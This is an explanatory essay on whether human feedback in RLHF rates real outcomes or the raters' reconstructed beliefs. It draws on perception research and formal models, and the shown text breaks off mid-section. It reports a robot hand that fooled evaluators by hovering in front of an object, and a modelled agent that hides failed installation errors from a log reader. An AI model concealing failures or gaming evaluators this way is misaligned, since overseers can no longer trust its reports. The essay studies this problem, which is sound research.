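# Whether human feedback rates outcomes or the evaluator's reconstructed picture of them

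## What a human rating is assumed to measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it for chat assistants, image generators and simulated robots, mostly where nobody can write down a formula for a good result. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. Evaluators watched videos of its attempts, and training steered it towards whatever they preferred. The hand ended up hovering between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen, and the evaluators rated it as one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the research, gives the hand as an example of a trained system that tricks its evaluators.

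Four things in that episode are easy to confuse. The outcome is what the system did: the hand hovered in front of the object and held nothing. The record is what the evaluators saw of the outcome, in this case a video from one camera. The reconstructed picture is what they believed after watching the video, that the hand was holding an object. The rating is the judgment they gave, which matched the reconstructed picture. The evaluators did not rate the outcome itself, because they had access to it only through the video.

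OpenAI showed the hand in a short animation and didn't report how many evaluators it fooled or how often. So the case shows only that a rating can fail to match the outcome. How often this happens with text, images and software agents is an empirical question, and studying it properly requires knowing what happens to a rating after someone gives it.

### From comparisons to a trained system

A programmer who wants a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg has no obvious function of the robot's sensors to maximise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues that introduced the method, gives this as a reason to ask people instead. Its system runs three processes at the same time. The agent, the system being trained, acts in its environment and learns by trial and error to get high scores from a neural network called the reward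 model. Software selects pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls a tie or says the two can't be compared. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores predict these choices. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and pairs the person could not compare are left out of the data.

The contractors who did most of this rating got a task description of one or two sentences and answered the average query in three to five seconds. The reward model saves their time by extending each judgment to a great deal of behaviour that nobody watched. An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to score all of it would be too expensive. OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 judgments, which took one evaluator less than an hour, while the robot needed roughly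 70 hours of simulated experience. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) estimate in *Learning through human feedback* that a person has to review around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour.

The reward model also affects which clips people see. Christiano and colleagues trained several copies of it and sent raters the pairs of clips on which the copies disagreed most. This directs human effort to the unclear cases. But if every rater makes the same mistake, all the copies will tend to learn it and agree with one another, so the software will be unlikely to send raters more pairs that involve it.

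The method for language models is similar. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn GPT-3, which continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed requests. They hired 40 contractors using a screening test. GPT-3 first learned to imitate sample answers that people had written, using about 13,000 prompts (the text a user types in). Contractors then ranked alternative outputs for prompts from a second set of about 33,000, and a reward model learned to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, the language model was trained on about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels, using only the reward model's scores. Ouyang and colleagues say this fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and they do not equate those preferences with human values at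 large.

Human judgment is only one source of such comparisons. Where a computer can check an answer, as it can for many mathematics problems, developers can pair a correct response with an incorrect one without asking a human rater. Many teams also use other AI models as judges. Human ratings matter most where no automatic check exists, and mistaken ratings are also hardest to notice there.

### The formula that connects value to choice

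To learn from choices, the reward model needs an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Write *r*(A) for the value of output A and *r*(B) for the value of output B. The probability that the rater prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

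The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in value. If A and B are worth the same, the rater picks A half the time. With A ahead by one unit the figure is 73%, by two units 88%, by three units 95%. Adding the same amount to both values changes nothing, so comparisons can reveal how far apart two outputs are and never how good either is in absolute terms. For a video clip, the value is the sum of the rewards at each moment of the clip. Fitting the model means choosing *r* so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible, and for each pair the penalty is

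$$-\log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$$

The formula treats the rater as someone who sees both outcomes, knows what each is worth, and compares them with some random error. The error matters a lot when the outcomes are close in value and hardly at all when they are far apart. Because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy comparisons, Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. With that change, even a much worse clip wins 5% of the time. The added error still favours the better clip as often as the worse one.

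The formula in the 2017 paper compares sequences of the agent's own observations and actions, which are also the reward model's input. The person sees a short movie, which the paper calls a visualization. The formula has no symbol for the movie or for the person's interpretation of it. This omission is harmless if the movie always lets a person see what matters.

If ratings do not track outcomes, more data will not help. Suppose that evaluators compare a hovering hand with a real but clumsy attempt to grasp an object, and 80% prefer the hovering hand because they think it has succeeded. Running the formula backwards gives a difference in value of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 units, in favour of hovering. Collecting ten thousand ratings instead of ten makes this estimate more precise, but it still favours the wrong behaviour, so the agent is trained to hover.

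In *Specification gaming*, a review of systems that satisfy a goal as stated but not as intended, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) draw a related distinction between inaccurate human feedback, to which they attribute the hovering hand, and reward models that generalise badly from sound feedback. They write that additional feedback can correct an agent that exploits a faulty reward model. That works when the evaluator can see the fault, but further clips of the hovering hand from the same camera would presumably have earned further approval.

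Not all specialists take the formula literally. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that it was a tool for matching players in games, and that using it to turn comparisons of text into reward values needs justification. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating it as an approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it gives a simple quantity to minimise. On that reading, *r* stands for whatever aspects of a response the annotator uses. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it gives up the claim that *r* measures the outcome. The formula can fit a rater who judges believed outcomes just as well as one who judges real outcomes, so a reward model's accuracy in predicting choices is not evidence that the choices were right.

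### Missing evidence and reconstruction error

A rater can form a false picture of an outcome because the record lacks something or because the rater misreads it. Missing evidence is a fact about the outcome that the record does not contain, so even a careful rater could not find it there. Reconstruction error is a difference between what the record contains and what the rater thinks it contains. For example, a rater makes a reconstruction error if she skips the paragraph of an answer that has a wrong figure in it, or if she misses a bug in the record because she does not know the programming language.

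The standard versions of the simulated robotics tasks used in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) deduct points for large torques, which are strong twisting forces at the joints that raters cannot see in a video. The longer version of the paper explains that the researchers therefore removed this deduction from the rewards they used to measure success. That is a sensible way to test a learning algorithm, but it meant the scores could not reflect any harm from ignoring large torques.

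The robot hand could be a case of missing evidence or of reconstruction error. A flat image from one camera carries little information about depth, which points to missing evidence. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easy to estimate. But depth may have been hard rather than impossible to estimate in the original video, and a slow, suspicious viewer might have caught the trick. Showing the same clips to people with more time and a warning would test this. The evidence was in the video if their ratings changed, and missing if only a second camera made a difference. The distinction matters in practice because extra time and better training for raters can correct a reconstruction error but cannot supply missing evidence.

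The written instructions for the 2017 contractors were an attempt to deal with both. Contractors were to choose the clip in which better things happen, and to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This rule forbids guessing, but it relies on people being able to distinguish what they saw from what they inferred. An evaluator who sincerely believed that the hand had closed on the object would have been following it. When the task was to keep a pendulum upright, contractors were to prefer a clip in which they could see it standing over one in which they could not see it at all. This counts missing evidence against the agent, and rewards staying in the frame as well as keeping balance.

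### Paid annotators and users who click a thumb

The people who supply ratings fall into two groups that work under very different conditions. Paid annotators follow written instructions and often judge answers to questions that somebody else asked. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, professional workforces produce the preference datasets for the most popular language models. Lambert writes that a typical contract runs for about six weeks, with data arriving in weekly batches, and that a smaller one costs roughly $500,000. Buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches while they and the vendor work out what the instructions should mean. Frontier models still involve this kind of work. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to workers from data platforms.

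Users rate outputs during ordinary use. A chat service may show a thumbs up and a thumbs down under each reply, or offer two replies and ask which is better. Image generators such as Midjourney present several pictures and log which one the user picks. Companies can also train on these clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT too eager to please and that used thumbs ratings from users as an additional reward signal.

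Users have a large advantage over annotators because they know what the request was for. Those who run the code or cook the recipe also see an outcome that annotators never do, although a thumbs-up or thumbs-down given straight after reading is based on the text alone. Nobody tells users what these ratings should mean, so they may reflect a correct answer, a pleasant tone or a quick reply. Lambert remarks, however, that users can think a model is less intelligent when it answers too fast. Users also choose whether to rate at all. Each rating covers a single response, so the formula for pairs does not apply to it directly.

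Outsiders can see little of either process. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released all their human preference data along with their methods for collecting it. Much of the evidence about raters therefore has to come from experiments that recreate the rating task.

### Three answers about what ratings follow

The most optimistic assumption, which is built into the Bradley–Terry formula, is that ratings follow outcomes with noise that averages out. On this view, raters get bored, slip and disagree, but their mistakes aren't systematic, so collecting enough ratings recovers what they value despite the bad ones. This is plausibly close to the truth for the backflip, since the clip shows the whole robot and a flip is easy to judge.

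The robot hand example suggests instead that ratings follow the rater's beliefs about outcomes, which may be reasonable given the record. If so, extra ratings measure those beliefs more precisely but add no information about the outcome itself. Measuring outcomes better requires better records, closer reading of them, or an explicit model of how raters form beliefs, which some theorists have tried to write down.

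Ratings may also be partly made up on the spot. A person asked which of two short poems is better may have no view until then, and may form one from the opening line, the length or a word in the instructions. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. To the extent that this happens, there is no settled judgment to recover from the dataset, even if the record is complete and the rater has taken in all of it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are judgments made under instructions, cultural context, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Disagreement alone does not show whether preferences were constructed, because random slips and different beliefs would also produce it.

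These accounts can all be true at once, for different tasks or even for a single click. Experiments can still distinguish them to some extent. If a researcher keeps the outcome fixed but changes the record the rater sees, by adding a camera or shortening a log, a rating based on the outcome should stay the same, while one based on the rater's belief should change. If the rater's picture of both outputs stays the same but the rating changes with the wording of the question, the rater is probably making up the preference while answering. Finding out what the rater believed is hard because a click on A or B does not record it.

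## Laboratory experiments on how people complete and filter what they see

For decades, psychologists have asked people what they saw, read or remembered, using striped patches, photographs, sentences and short films rather than AI outputs. Because these materials are simple, the experimenter knows exactly what they contain and can compare that with what participants report. Ordinary rating work rarely allows this comparison, so reconstruction errors can easily go unnoticed.

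The errors either add something to what people saw or leave something out. People fill in when they report something they were not shown because the surroundings imply it, and they interpolate when they supply the steps between two moments they saw. They filter when they miss something in plain view, usually because their attention was elsewhere or they did not expect it.

### Perception as inference

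What reaches the eye is usually compatible with more than one state of the world. According to a long-standing account of perception, people settle on one of them by combining the evidence with what they already expect, much as Bayes' rule in probability theory prescribes. Suppose a viewer watches a footballer run up to a ball, and that in the viewer's experience 90% of such run-ups end with the foot touching it. The viewer gets only a blurred glimpse of the foot, and a glimpse like this one is twice as likely when the foot misses as when it connects. The odds of contact are then

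$$\frac{P(\text{contact} \mid \text{glimpse})}{P(\text{miss} \mid \text{glimpse})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{1}{2} = 4.5$$

which is a probability of 82%. The glimpse favoured a miss, and the viewer still believes in the kick. If the next shot shows the ball in flight, and a flying ball is ten times as likely after contact as after a miss, the odds rise to 45 to 1, or 98%. A sharp view of the foot could have overturned the expectation. If that view were 50 times as likely after a miss, the odds before the second shot would be 9 to 50, or 15%.

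Relying on expectation works well in ordinary conditions. A viewer who assumed contact every time would be right in 90 run-ups out of 100. In the other ten, the viewer would assume contact that didn't happen, and other viewers with the same experience would make the same mistake. Relying on expectation also works only if later run-ups resemble earlier ones. When training rewards whatever looks successful, as it did with the hovering robot hand, failures that look like successes can become common, making expectations formed on ordinary behaviour less reliable.

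### Filling in patterns, objects and scenes

Each eye has a blind spot, a patch with no light-sensitive cells where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Even with one eye closed, people see the surrounding pattern continue across this patch instead of a hole.

Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues used the blind spot to test how much people trust what they have filled in, in *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*. Participants (100, according to IFLScience's *Seeing is not believing*) looked at two striped patches and chose the one with unbroken stripes. Some patches had an inset in the middle, about half the size of an average blind spot, with stripes at right angles to the rest. When the inset fell inside the blind spot, participants still saw unbroken stripes.

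On the most informative trials, both patches were unbroken and one lay partly in the blind spot. Someone who weighed information by its reliability would choose the other patch, because the blind spot could be hiding an inset, but participants tended to choose the one partly in the blind spot. This counts against the simplest version of the inference account, in which people discount unreliable information. It also means that a strong impression of having seen something is poor evidence that it was there.

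The same tendency extends to objects that are partly or briefly out of sight. Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019), in *Filling the gap despite full attention*, give the example of a circle partly covered by a square, which people see as a whole circle. They also describe the tunnel effect, in which an object moves behind a screen, an object comes out on the other side after a suitable delay, and observers see one object passing through, even if its features have changed on the way. In such errors, people assume that objects are whole and persist over time, which is nearly always correct in daily life.

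Similarly, people can remember a photograph as showing more of the scene than it did, adding what would plausibly have continued past the edge of the frame. Helene Intraub and Michael Richardson described this effect, called boundary extension, in 1989, and Boger and Strickland (2025) include it in their list of distortions.

### Missing what is in plain view

Filtering can be as strong as filling in. In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1996) showed people a repeating sequence: a photograph of a real scene for 240 milliseconds, a blank screen for 80, an altered version of the photograph for 240, and another blank for 80. In the altered version, one object had vanished, changed colour or moved. In the full paper, Rensink and colleagues (1997) reported that observers had extreme difficulty finding the change, although it was large and appeared in every cycle. For one pair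 of pictures, finding it took more than ten seconds on average, or about 16 cycles. Without the blanks, people found the changes easily because the flickering object caught their attention.

This effect is called change blindness. People found the changes much faster after a verbal hint, so poor visibility does not explain it. Surprise does not explain it either, because people missed changes that Rensink and colleagues had told them to expect. They easily spotted changes to objects that had been mentioned in a brief description of the scene. People wrongly assume that the scene is stable, particularly in the parts that nobody has marked as important. A rater who compares two nearly identical images side by side probably has a similar difficulty, since the eyes have to move between them and the difference does not flicker.

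People can also miss a single event that lasts for several seconds. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked observers to watch a film of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla costume walked through the game for five seconds. Of 192 observers, 46% did not report it. This is called inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible while attending to something else.

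The observers' task strongly affected how many of them missed the intruder. Of those who kept a single count of passes, 36% missed it, compared with 55% of those who counted bounced and thrown passes separately. The gorilla was black, and 73% of the people following the white team missed it, compared with 42% of those following the black team. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, found that colour made an even bigger difference on a computer display. Participants counted how often black or white squares bounced off the edges of a box while an extra shape crossed it for five seconds. When the shape was the colour of the squares they were counting, 29% missed it, compared with 87% when it was the colour of the squares they were ignoring.

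Instructions therefore affect what people notice as well as how they judge it. If a rater's guidelines cover only tone and helpfulness, the rater may miss a false date much as many viewers missed the gorilla, although nobody ran these experiments to test that.

Expertise makes people somewhat less likely to miss unexpected objects. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* cites evidence that skilled basketball players notice the gorilla in the film more often than novices do. It also describes a study by Trafton Drew and colleagues, who asked radiologists and novices to search stacks of chest scans for lung nodules and put a picture of a gorilla into several slices. Four of the 24 radiologists noticed it, and none of the novices did.

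A gorilla in a lung scan has no medical meaning, so ignoring it could be efficient. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on the effect in radiology, and some of these used findings that a doctor would want to know about, such as a large breast mass. Such findings are much closer to a serious error in an AI answer than a gorilla is.

### How much people take in without reporting it

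All of these rates rely on people saying whether they noticed anything. Nartker and colleagues argue that this is a poor measure, because someone who half-saw a shape may answer no if they are unsure or worry that a yes would suggest they were neglecting the counting. They tested this in five experiments with more than 25,000 people in total.

In the simplest experiment, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared off to one side for a fifth of a second. About 29% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them there had been a line and asked whether it was on the left or the right. Of this group, 63.6% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If some of them knew the answer and the rest guessed, about 27% of the group knew. In another experiment, 204 people who were highly confident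 that they had noticed nothing answered the same question, and as a group they also did better than chance.

The team also showed some participants no extra object at all. This allowed them to separate how much information people had from how willing they were to say yes, using signal detection theory. Write *H* for the share of people who say yes when the object is there and *F* for the share who say yes when it is not. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity and bias are then

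$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

A *d′* of zero means that people cannot tell the two situations apart, and a positive *c* means that they tend to answer no. In the largest experiment, *H* was 0.71 and *F* was 0.073, which gives a *d′* of about 2.0 and a *c* of 0.45. People were therefore good at telling whether something had appeared, but they leaned towards answering that it had not.

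This is a serious objection to the claim that inattention makes people completely blind to an object, and it matters for theories of consciousness. It matters less for ratings, because people who denied noticing the object had little information about it. In the same large experiment, where the object stayed on screen for five seconds, these people had a *d′* of 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for its shape. An unbiased person with that sensitivity would answer about 52% of colour questions and 55% of shape questions correctly. Their answers about which side it was on were no better than guesses. Each participant was shown only one unexpected object, so the results describe groups and do not identify which individuals had seen something.

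The reluctance to say yes may matter more in practice. A rater who ticks "no problems found" may have had a faint doubt about one sentence, and asking specifically about that sentence would sometimes reveal the doubt. A rater who only clicks a preference has no obvious way to report it.

A different objection is that people take in much more of a scene than they can list. Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher have argued that people see a few items in detail and the rest as summary statistics, such as the average size or colour of a group. The evidence for such summaries goes back to an experiment by Dan Ariely, described in *Value associations bias ensemble perception*, in which observers saw up to 16 circles of different sizes for half a second. They could judge the average size to within about 4%, but could not say whether a particular circle had been in the set.

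Later work suggests that the summaries are richer than an average. In *Explicit access to detailed representations of feature distributions*, observers who briefly saw a set of coloured items could report how common each colour was. Hansmann-Roth, Kristjánsson and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociating implicit and explicit ensemble representations reveals the limits of visual perception*, argue that people perceive more about such statistics than they report. There is also a philosophical dispute over whether summaries can account for what seeing is like. *An embarrassment of richnesses* points out that if people experienced only the average of a group of circles, the circles should all look the same size.

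However that dispute is resolved, a good summary does not include the item that differs from the rest. Someone can form an accurate impression of the general quality of a picture or a page without noticing that one hand has six fingers. Errors from this source are biased towards the typical item, and they affect a rating most when a single defect matters more than the average quality.

### Reading for the expected meaning

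People also filter what they read. Keith Rayner and other psychologists who tracked readers' eyes found that people do not look directly at every word, and that they skip a word more often when the sentence makes it predictable. This usually does no harm, but readers may miss an error where they feel sure of what comes next.

Readers can also look at a wrong word and still miss the error. In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. They missed the mistake because Moses fits the story, but they would notice a name from outside the Bible. So readers are most likely to miss errors that are close to the truth, which are also the errors a fluent writer is likely to make.

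Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues found that readers often settle for an interpretation that is good enough for the moment. After reading "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", many people say that the man hunted the deer. The grammar doesn't support this, because "the deer" has to be the subject of "ran". Readers work out that the deer ran but keep their first idea that the man hunted it, so they end up with a scene that makes sense but that the sentence did not describe.

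Readers interpolate when two sentences need a link between them. Strickland and Keil (2011), in *Event completion*, describe an experiment in which some people read that Dorothy poured water on a bonfire and the bonfire went out, while others read that she poured the water next to the bonfire. The first group then confirmed the statement "water extinguishes fire" faster, apparently because they had already supplied the unstated cause. Writers rely on this all the time, and a text that spelled out every link would be tiresome. But a reader may also supply a step that the writer had no grounds for, and credit the writer with it.

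### Remembering a kick that was not in the film

Strickland and Keil tested whether people make the same kind of link when they watch events. They filmed clips of about 30 seconds showing actions such as kicking a ball, putting a golf ball and throwing a card. They cut the moment of contact or release from some clips, removing a little over a third of a second on average, and made the cut fit the natural flow of the film. Participants then looked at still pictures, one of which showed the contact, and said whether each had appeared in the clip.

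The 58 participants were divided into three groups. After the cut, one group saw the ball fly off. Another saw something irrelevant from the same place, such as a person walking. The third saw the first group's footage with its segments in reverse order. Each person saw three complete clips and three incomplete ones. The table shows the share of incomplete clips after which people wrongly said they had seen the contact, both in this experiment and in a repeat with new films and 58 new participants.

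| What followed the cut | Original films | New films |
|---|---|---|
| The ball in flight | 74% | 55% |
| Irrelevant footage | 51% | 28% |
| Segments in reverse order | 47% | 27% |

The groups did not differ in how often they accepted other pictures that had not been in the film, so seeing the ball fly had not made people more willing to accept pictures in general. The error also developed quickly. When the contact picture came first, about a second after the clip ended, roughly 80% of people who had seen the ball fly accepted it.

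With the original films, however, half the answers were wrong even when nothing in the second shot implied a kick, perhaps because a picture of someone kicking a ball fits any film about kicking a ball. Showing the ball in flight raised the error rate by 23 percentage points in one experiment and 27 in the other.

These participants did not know what to look for, and may have inferred the kick only when they saw the picture. Papenmeier and colleagues removed that possibility by telling 64 students that the moment of contact would be missing from half the clips. The clips came from a professional football match, and the cut removed 160 milliseconds. In one version of the task, students pressed a key as soon as they saw the contact. They still reported seeing a missing contact more often when the next shot showed the ball in flight than when it showed something unrelated. In another version,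 they answered after each clip and rated their confidence, and they were not noticeably less sure of these mistakes.

The next experiment tested which part of the film caused the false reports. If people predict the kick from the run-up, they should report it even when the screen goes white after the cut, but if they infer it from what follows, the white screen should prevent the error. Among 40 new students, false reports rose only when the film showed the ball flying. The viewers had inferred the kick from its result and thought they had seen it. This corresponds to the second step in the numerical example, where the flying ball raised the odds of contact after the event.

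Football players and referees also fill in missing moments of contact. *Seeing the unseen* (Brockhoff, Huff and colleagues, 2016) compared 42 students who had no interest in football with 16 players and 16 active FIFA referees. The players and referees were better at recognising ordinary moments from the clips and more confident in their answers, but they were no better than the students at noticing that the contact was missing. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest advantage for the experts, although a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by about five to one.

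The cause of the effect is still disputed. *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations* found as much filling in with unfamiliar events as with familiar ones, which suggests that people do not need a stored script for kicking a ball. *Object persistence explains event completion* proposes that seeing the same object persist across the gap may be enough. Either explanation would allow the error to occur with actions a viewer has never seen.

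Longer gaps can also go unnoticed. In an older study by Darren Newtson and Gretchen Engquist, described by Papenmeier and colleagues, viewers watched films with pieces missing and tried to detect the cuts. They detected longer cuts more often than shorter ones when the cuts fell between actions, but they detected few cuts of any length in the middle of an action. Errors about events therefore tend towards a coherent sequence of cause and effect, and a record that shows only the start and the result of an action makes such errors more likely.

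### Judging an episode by its peak and its end

To give a whole episode a single rating, people must recall what happened and decide how much each moment counts. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) contrast two ways of weighing the moments. One is to add up the pleasure or discomfort of every moment, which makes a longer unpleasant episode necessarily worse. The other is to average a few remembered snapshots, in which case length hardly matters.

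They tested this with short, plotless films, such as one of penguins diving off a glacier. Each of 32 students saw some films in a version about 37 seconds long and others in a version three times as long. The students moved a slider to show how they felt from moment to moment, and after each film they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line. For the pleasant films, the marks averaged 49.7 for the short versions and 52.9 for the long ones, a difference well within chance. When the length of an experience has little effect on how people rate it afterward, psychologists call this duration neglect.

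In earlier work by Carol Varey and Daniel Kahneman, participants judged a written record of somebody else's experience, which is closer to what a rater of AI behaviour does. They read series of discomfort ratings, supposedly taken every five minutes from a person who was, for example, standing in an awkward position. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it adds five minutes of discomfort. A formula that used only the worst moment and the last one accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgments, and length added 3%. Fredrickson and Kahneman call this formula the peak and end rule.

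In this example, the discomfort ratings total 19 for the longer series and 15 for the shorter one, so anyone who added them up would call the longer series worse. The peak-end rule correctly predicts that it will seem milder, because its peak and end average 6, compared with 8 for the shorter series. But averaging all the ratings predicts the same result, since that average falls from 5 to 4.75. The judgments therefore rule out adding up, but they do not show that people ignore the middle of the series.

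Kahneman and other colleagues found the same pattern with real pain. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes the experiment. Participants held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. On another occasion, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. When they had to repeat one of the two, most chose the longer.

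Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined 174 results from this literature. Peak-and-end scores had a correlation of 0.58 with people's overall evaluations, so they account for about a third of the variation. The effect of duration was close to zero, which is good evidence for duration neglect. The peak and the end predicted evaluations about as well as the simple average of all the moments, but no better. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports a similar result for mental work. After a demanding task, the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict how much effort people remembered, but the total did not.

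The ending also seems to lose its influence in some settings. Stephanie Tully and Tom Meyvis argued in 2016 that people do not inherently give endings extra weight. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study of how people in three countries rated a whole day. The best predictor of their ratings was the average of their feelings weighted by how long each lasted, and they largely ignored how the day ended.

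The safest conclusion from this research is that length alone may have little effect on how people rate long AI outputs. An agent that struggles for an hour and one that struggles for ten minutes could leave a similar impression if their typical and worst moments were alike. Raters might also strongly prefer good endings, but the evidence for this comes mostly from people judging pain and pleasure. Someone rating work has a better reason to care about the ending than they do, because the result often appears there.

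### From laboratory participants to paid raters

Paid raters have advantages that most of these participants lacked. They have written guidelines, they can often reread a text or replay a clip, and a client may reject careless work. But they also do the same task for hours, sometimes spending a few seconds on each judgment, as the contractors in the 2017 robotics study did. Many of the participants were students who received course credit or a small fixed fee and lost nothing by being wrong. The results therefore don't show how much accuracy would improve with better pay.

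These experiments give some idea of which errors extra care would reduce. A verbal hint made hidden changes easy to find. In an early version of the basketball experiment, people who watched the film without counting always noticed the woman with the umbrella. A rater who knows which defect to look for, and has no competing task, should miss it far less often. Event completion is harder to prevent, since it occurred despite an explicit warning in one study and among people with professional refereeing experience in another. But viewers who were warned could still tell complete clips from incomplete ones much of the time, and they could not replay clips in slow motion, which might have helped a great deal.

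The error rates from these experiments can't be used to predict how many raters will overlook a bug in a program or a wrong dose in a medical answer. Simons and Chabris ran 16 versions of their experiment, with 12 people in each, and the share who missed the intruder ranged from 0% to 92%. A figure such as 46% is an average over the versions they happened to choose.

Raters also answer a different question from the people in these experiments, who were asked whether they had seen the ball being kicked. A rater says which of two outputs is better. Someone can miss a false date and still choose the better answer for other reasons, or notice the date and decide that it doesn't matter. To find out how often reconstruction errors change a rating, researchers need to plant known defects in outputs and have people rate them. They have begun to do this with text and with generated images, which they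 show people for longer or shorter times. With text, they have also tested for choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they did not make.

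## Mathematical models of a rater who judges a believed outcome

The Bradley–Terry formula compares the values of two outcomes and has no term for what the rater believes about them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds one and works out what behaviour training selects when raters judge what they believe happened but the training software treats their ratings as judgments of the outcome itself. The results are theorems and small simulations with an artificial rater, so they can't show how often real raters are mistaken.

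### Adding a belief to the formula

An agent passes through a sequence of states, such as "drivers installed" followed by "second installation failed". Write *s* for the whole sequence and *G*(*s*) for its true value to the rater, which is the sum of the rewards of its states. The rater sees only a record *o*, such as a log file, and several sequences may produce the same record. From *o* she forms a belief *B*(*s* | *o*), which gives a probability to each sequence that might have happened. The value she expects is then

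$$V(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

and the probability that she prefers record *o* to record *o′* is

$$P(o \succ o') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(V(o) - V(o'))}}$$

β is positive, and it is larger when the rater more consistently picks the record she values more. The formula is the usual one, except that expected values replace true values. The rater does not have to reason well, since *B* can be any set of probabilities that add up to one.

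The training software is not given *B* and fits the ordinary formula. Lang and colleagues show that if each state always produces the same observation and comparisons are unlimited, the software learns the value the rater expects when she looks at the record of *s*. This is the apparent value, *G*<sub>obs</sub>(*s*). A policy, meaning an agent's rule for choosing actions, has a true average value *J* and an apparent average value *J*<sub>obs</sub>. Standard RLHF selects the policy with the highest *J*<sub>obs</sub>, the one whose behaviour looks best to the rater on average. So does direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

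### Hiding a failed installation

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a computer. It can then stop, install CUDA normally, or install CUDA with a command suffix that discards error messages. CUDA is Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The rater reads a log of the commands' output. A successful installation appears in the log either way, but a failed one leaves no trace if the agent used the suffix. A log that mentions only the drivers could therefore mean that the agent stopped there or that its CUDA installation failed and it hid the error.

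Working drivers are worth 1 and a working copy of CUDA is worth 10. A failed CUDA installation costs 5, and a hidden failure costs 5 + *r*, where *r* is the rater's extra dislike of concealment. Let *h* be her suspicion, the probability she gives to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers. To her, that log is worth

$$(1-h)\cdot 1 + h\,(1 - 5 - r) = 1 - h(5+r)$$

while a log with a visible error is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the error looks better whenever

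$$h < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

If *r* is 1, the threshold is 5/6, or 83%. A rater who thinks it 75% likely that the agent concealed a failure still rewards the concealment, because a log that shows no error might mean that nothing failed, while a visible error rules that out. Even if concealment doubles the harm of a failure, so that *r* is 5, she has to think concealment more than 50% likely before she stops rewarding it.

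The table gives the values of the three policies when the installation succeeds half the time, *r* is 1 and *h* is 50%.

| After installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the hidden installation, although an open one would serve the rater best. When Lang and colleagues simulated the training with many combinations of *r* and *h*, the learned policy switched exactly where the formula predicts.

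Making raters more suspicious does not always solve this problem. With the numbers in the table, suspicion above 83% produces the right policy. But if the installation works less than one time in three, no value of *h* leads standard RLHF to the best policy. That policy is to stop after the drivers, since trying is likely to do more harm than good. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, whereas an agent that hides errors leaves it only when it fails and otherwise shows a success. Hiding therefore looks better than stopping at every level of suspicion. Training with a trusting rater produces an agent that hides errors, and training with a very suspicious one produces an agent that attempts the installation and leaves any errors visible. If the chance of success is 10% and *h* is 90%, stopping is worth 1 but looks like −4.4 to the rater, so training selects the attempt with visible errors,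 which is worth −2.5 and also looks like −2.5.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how far the rater is wrong about a sequence with two quantities:

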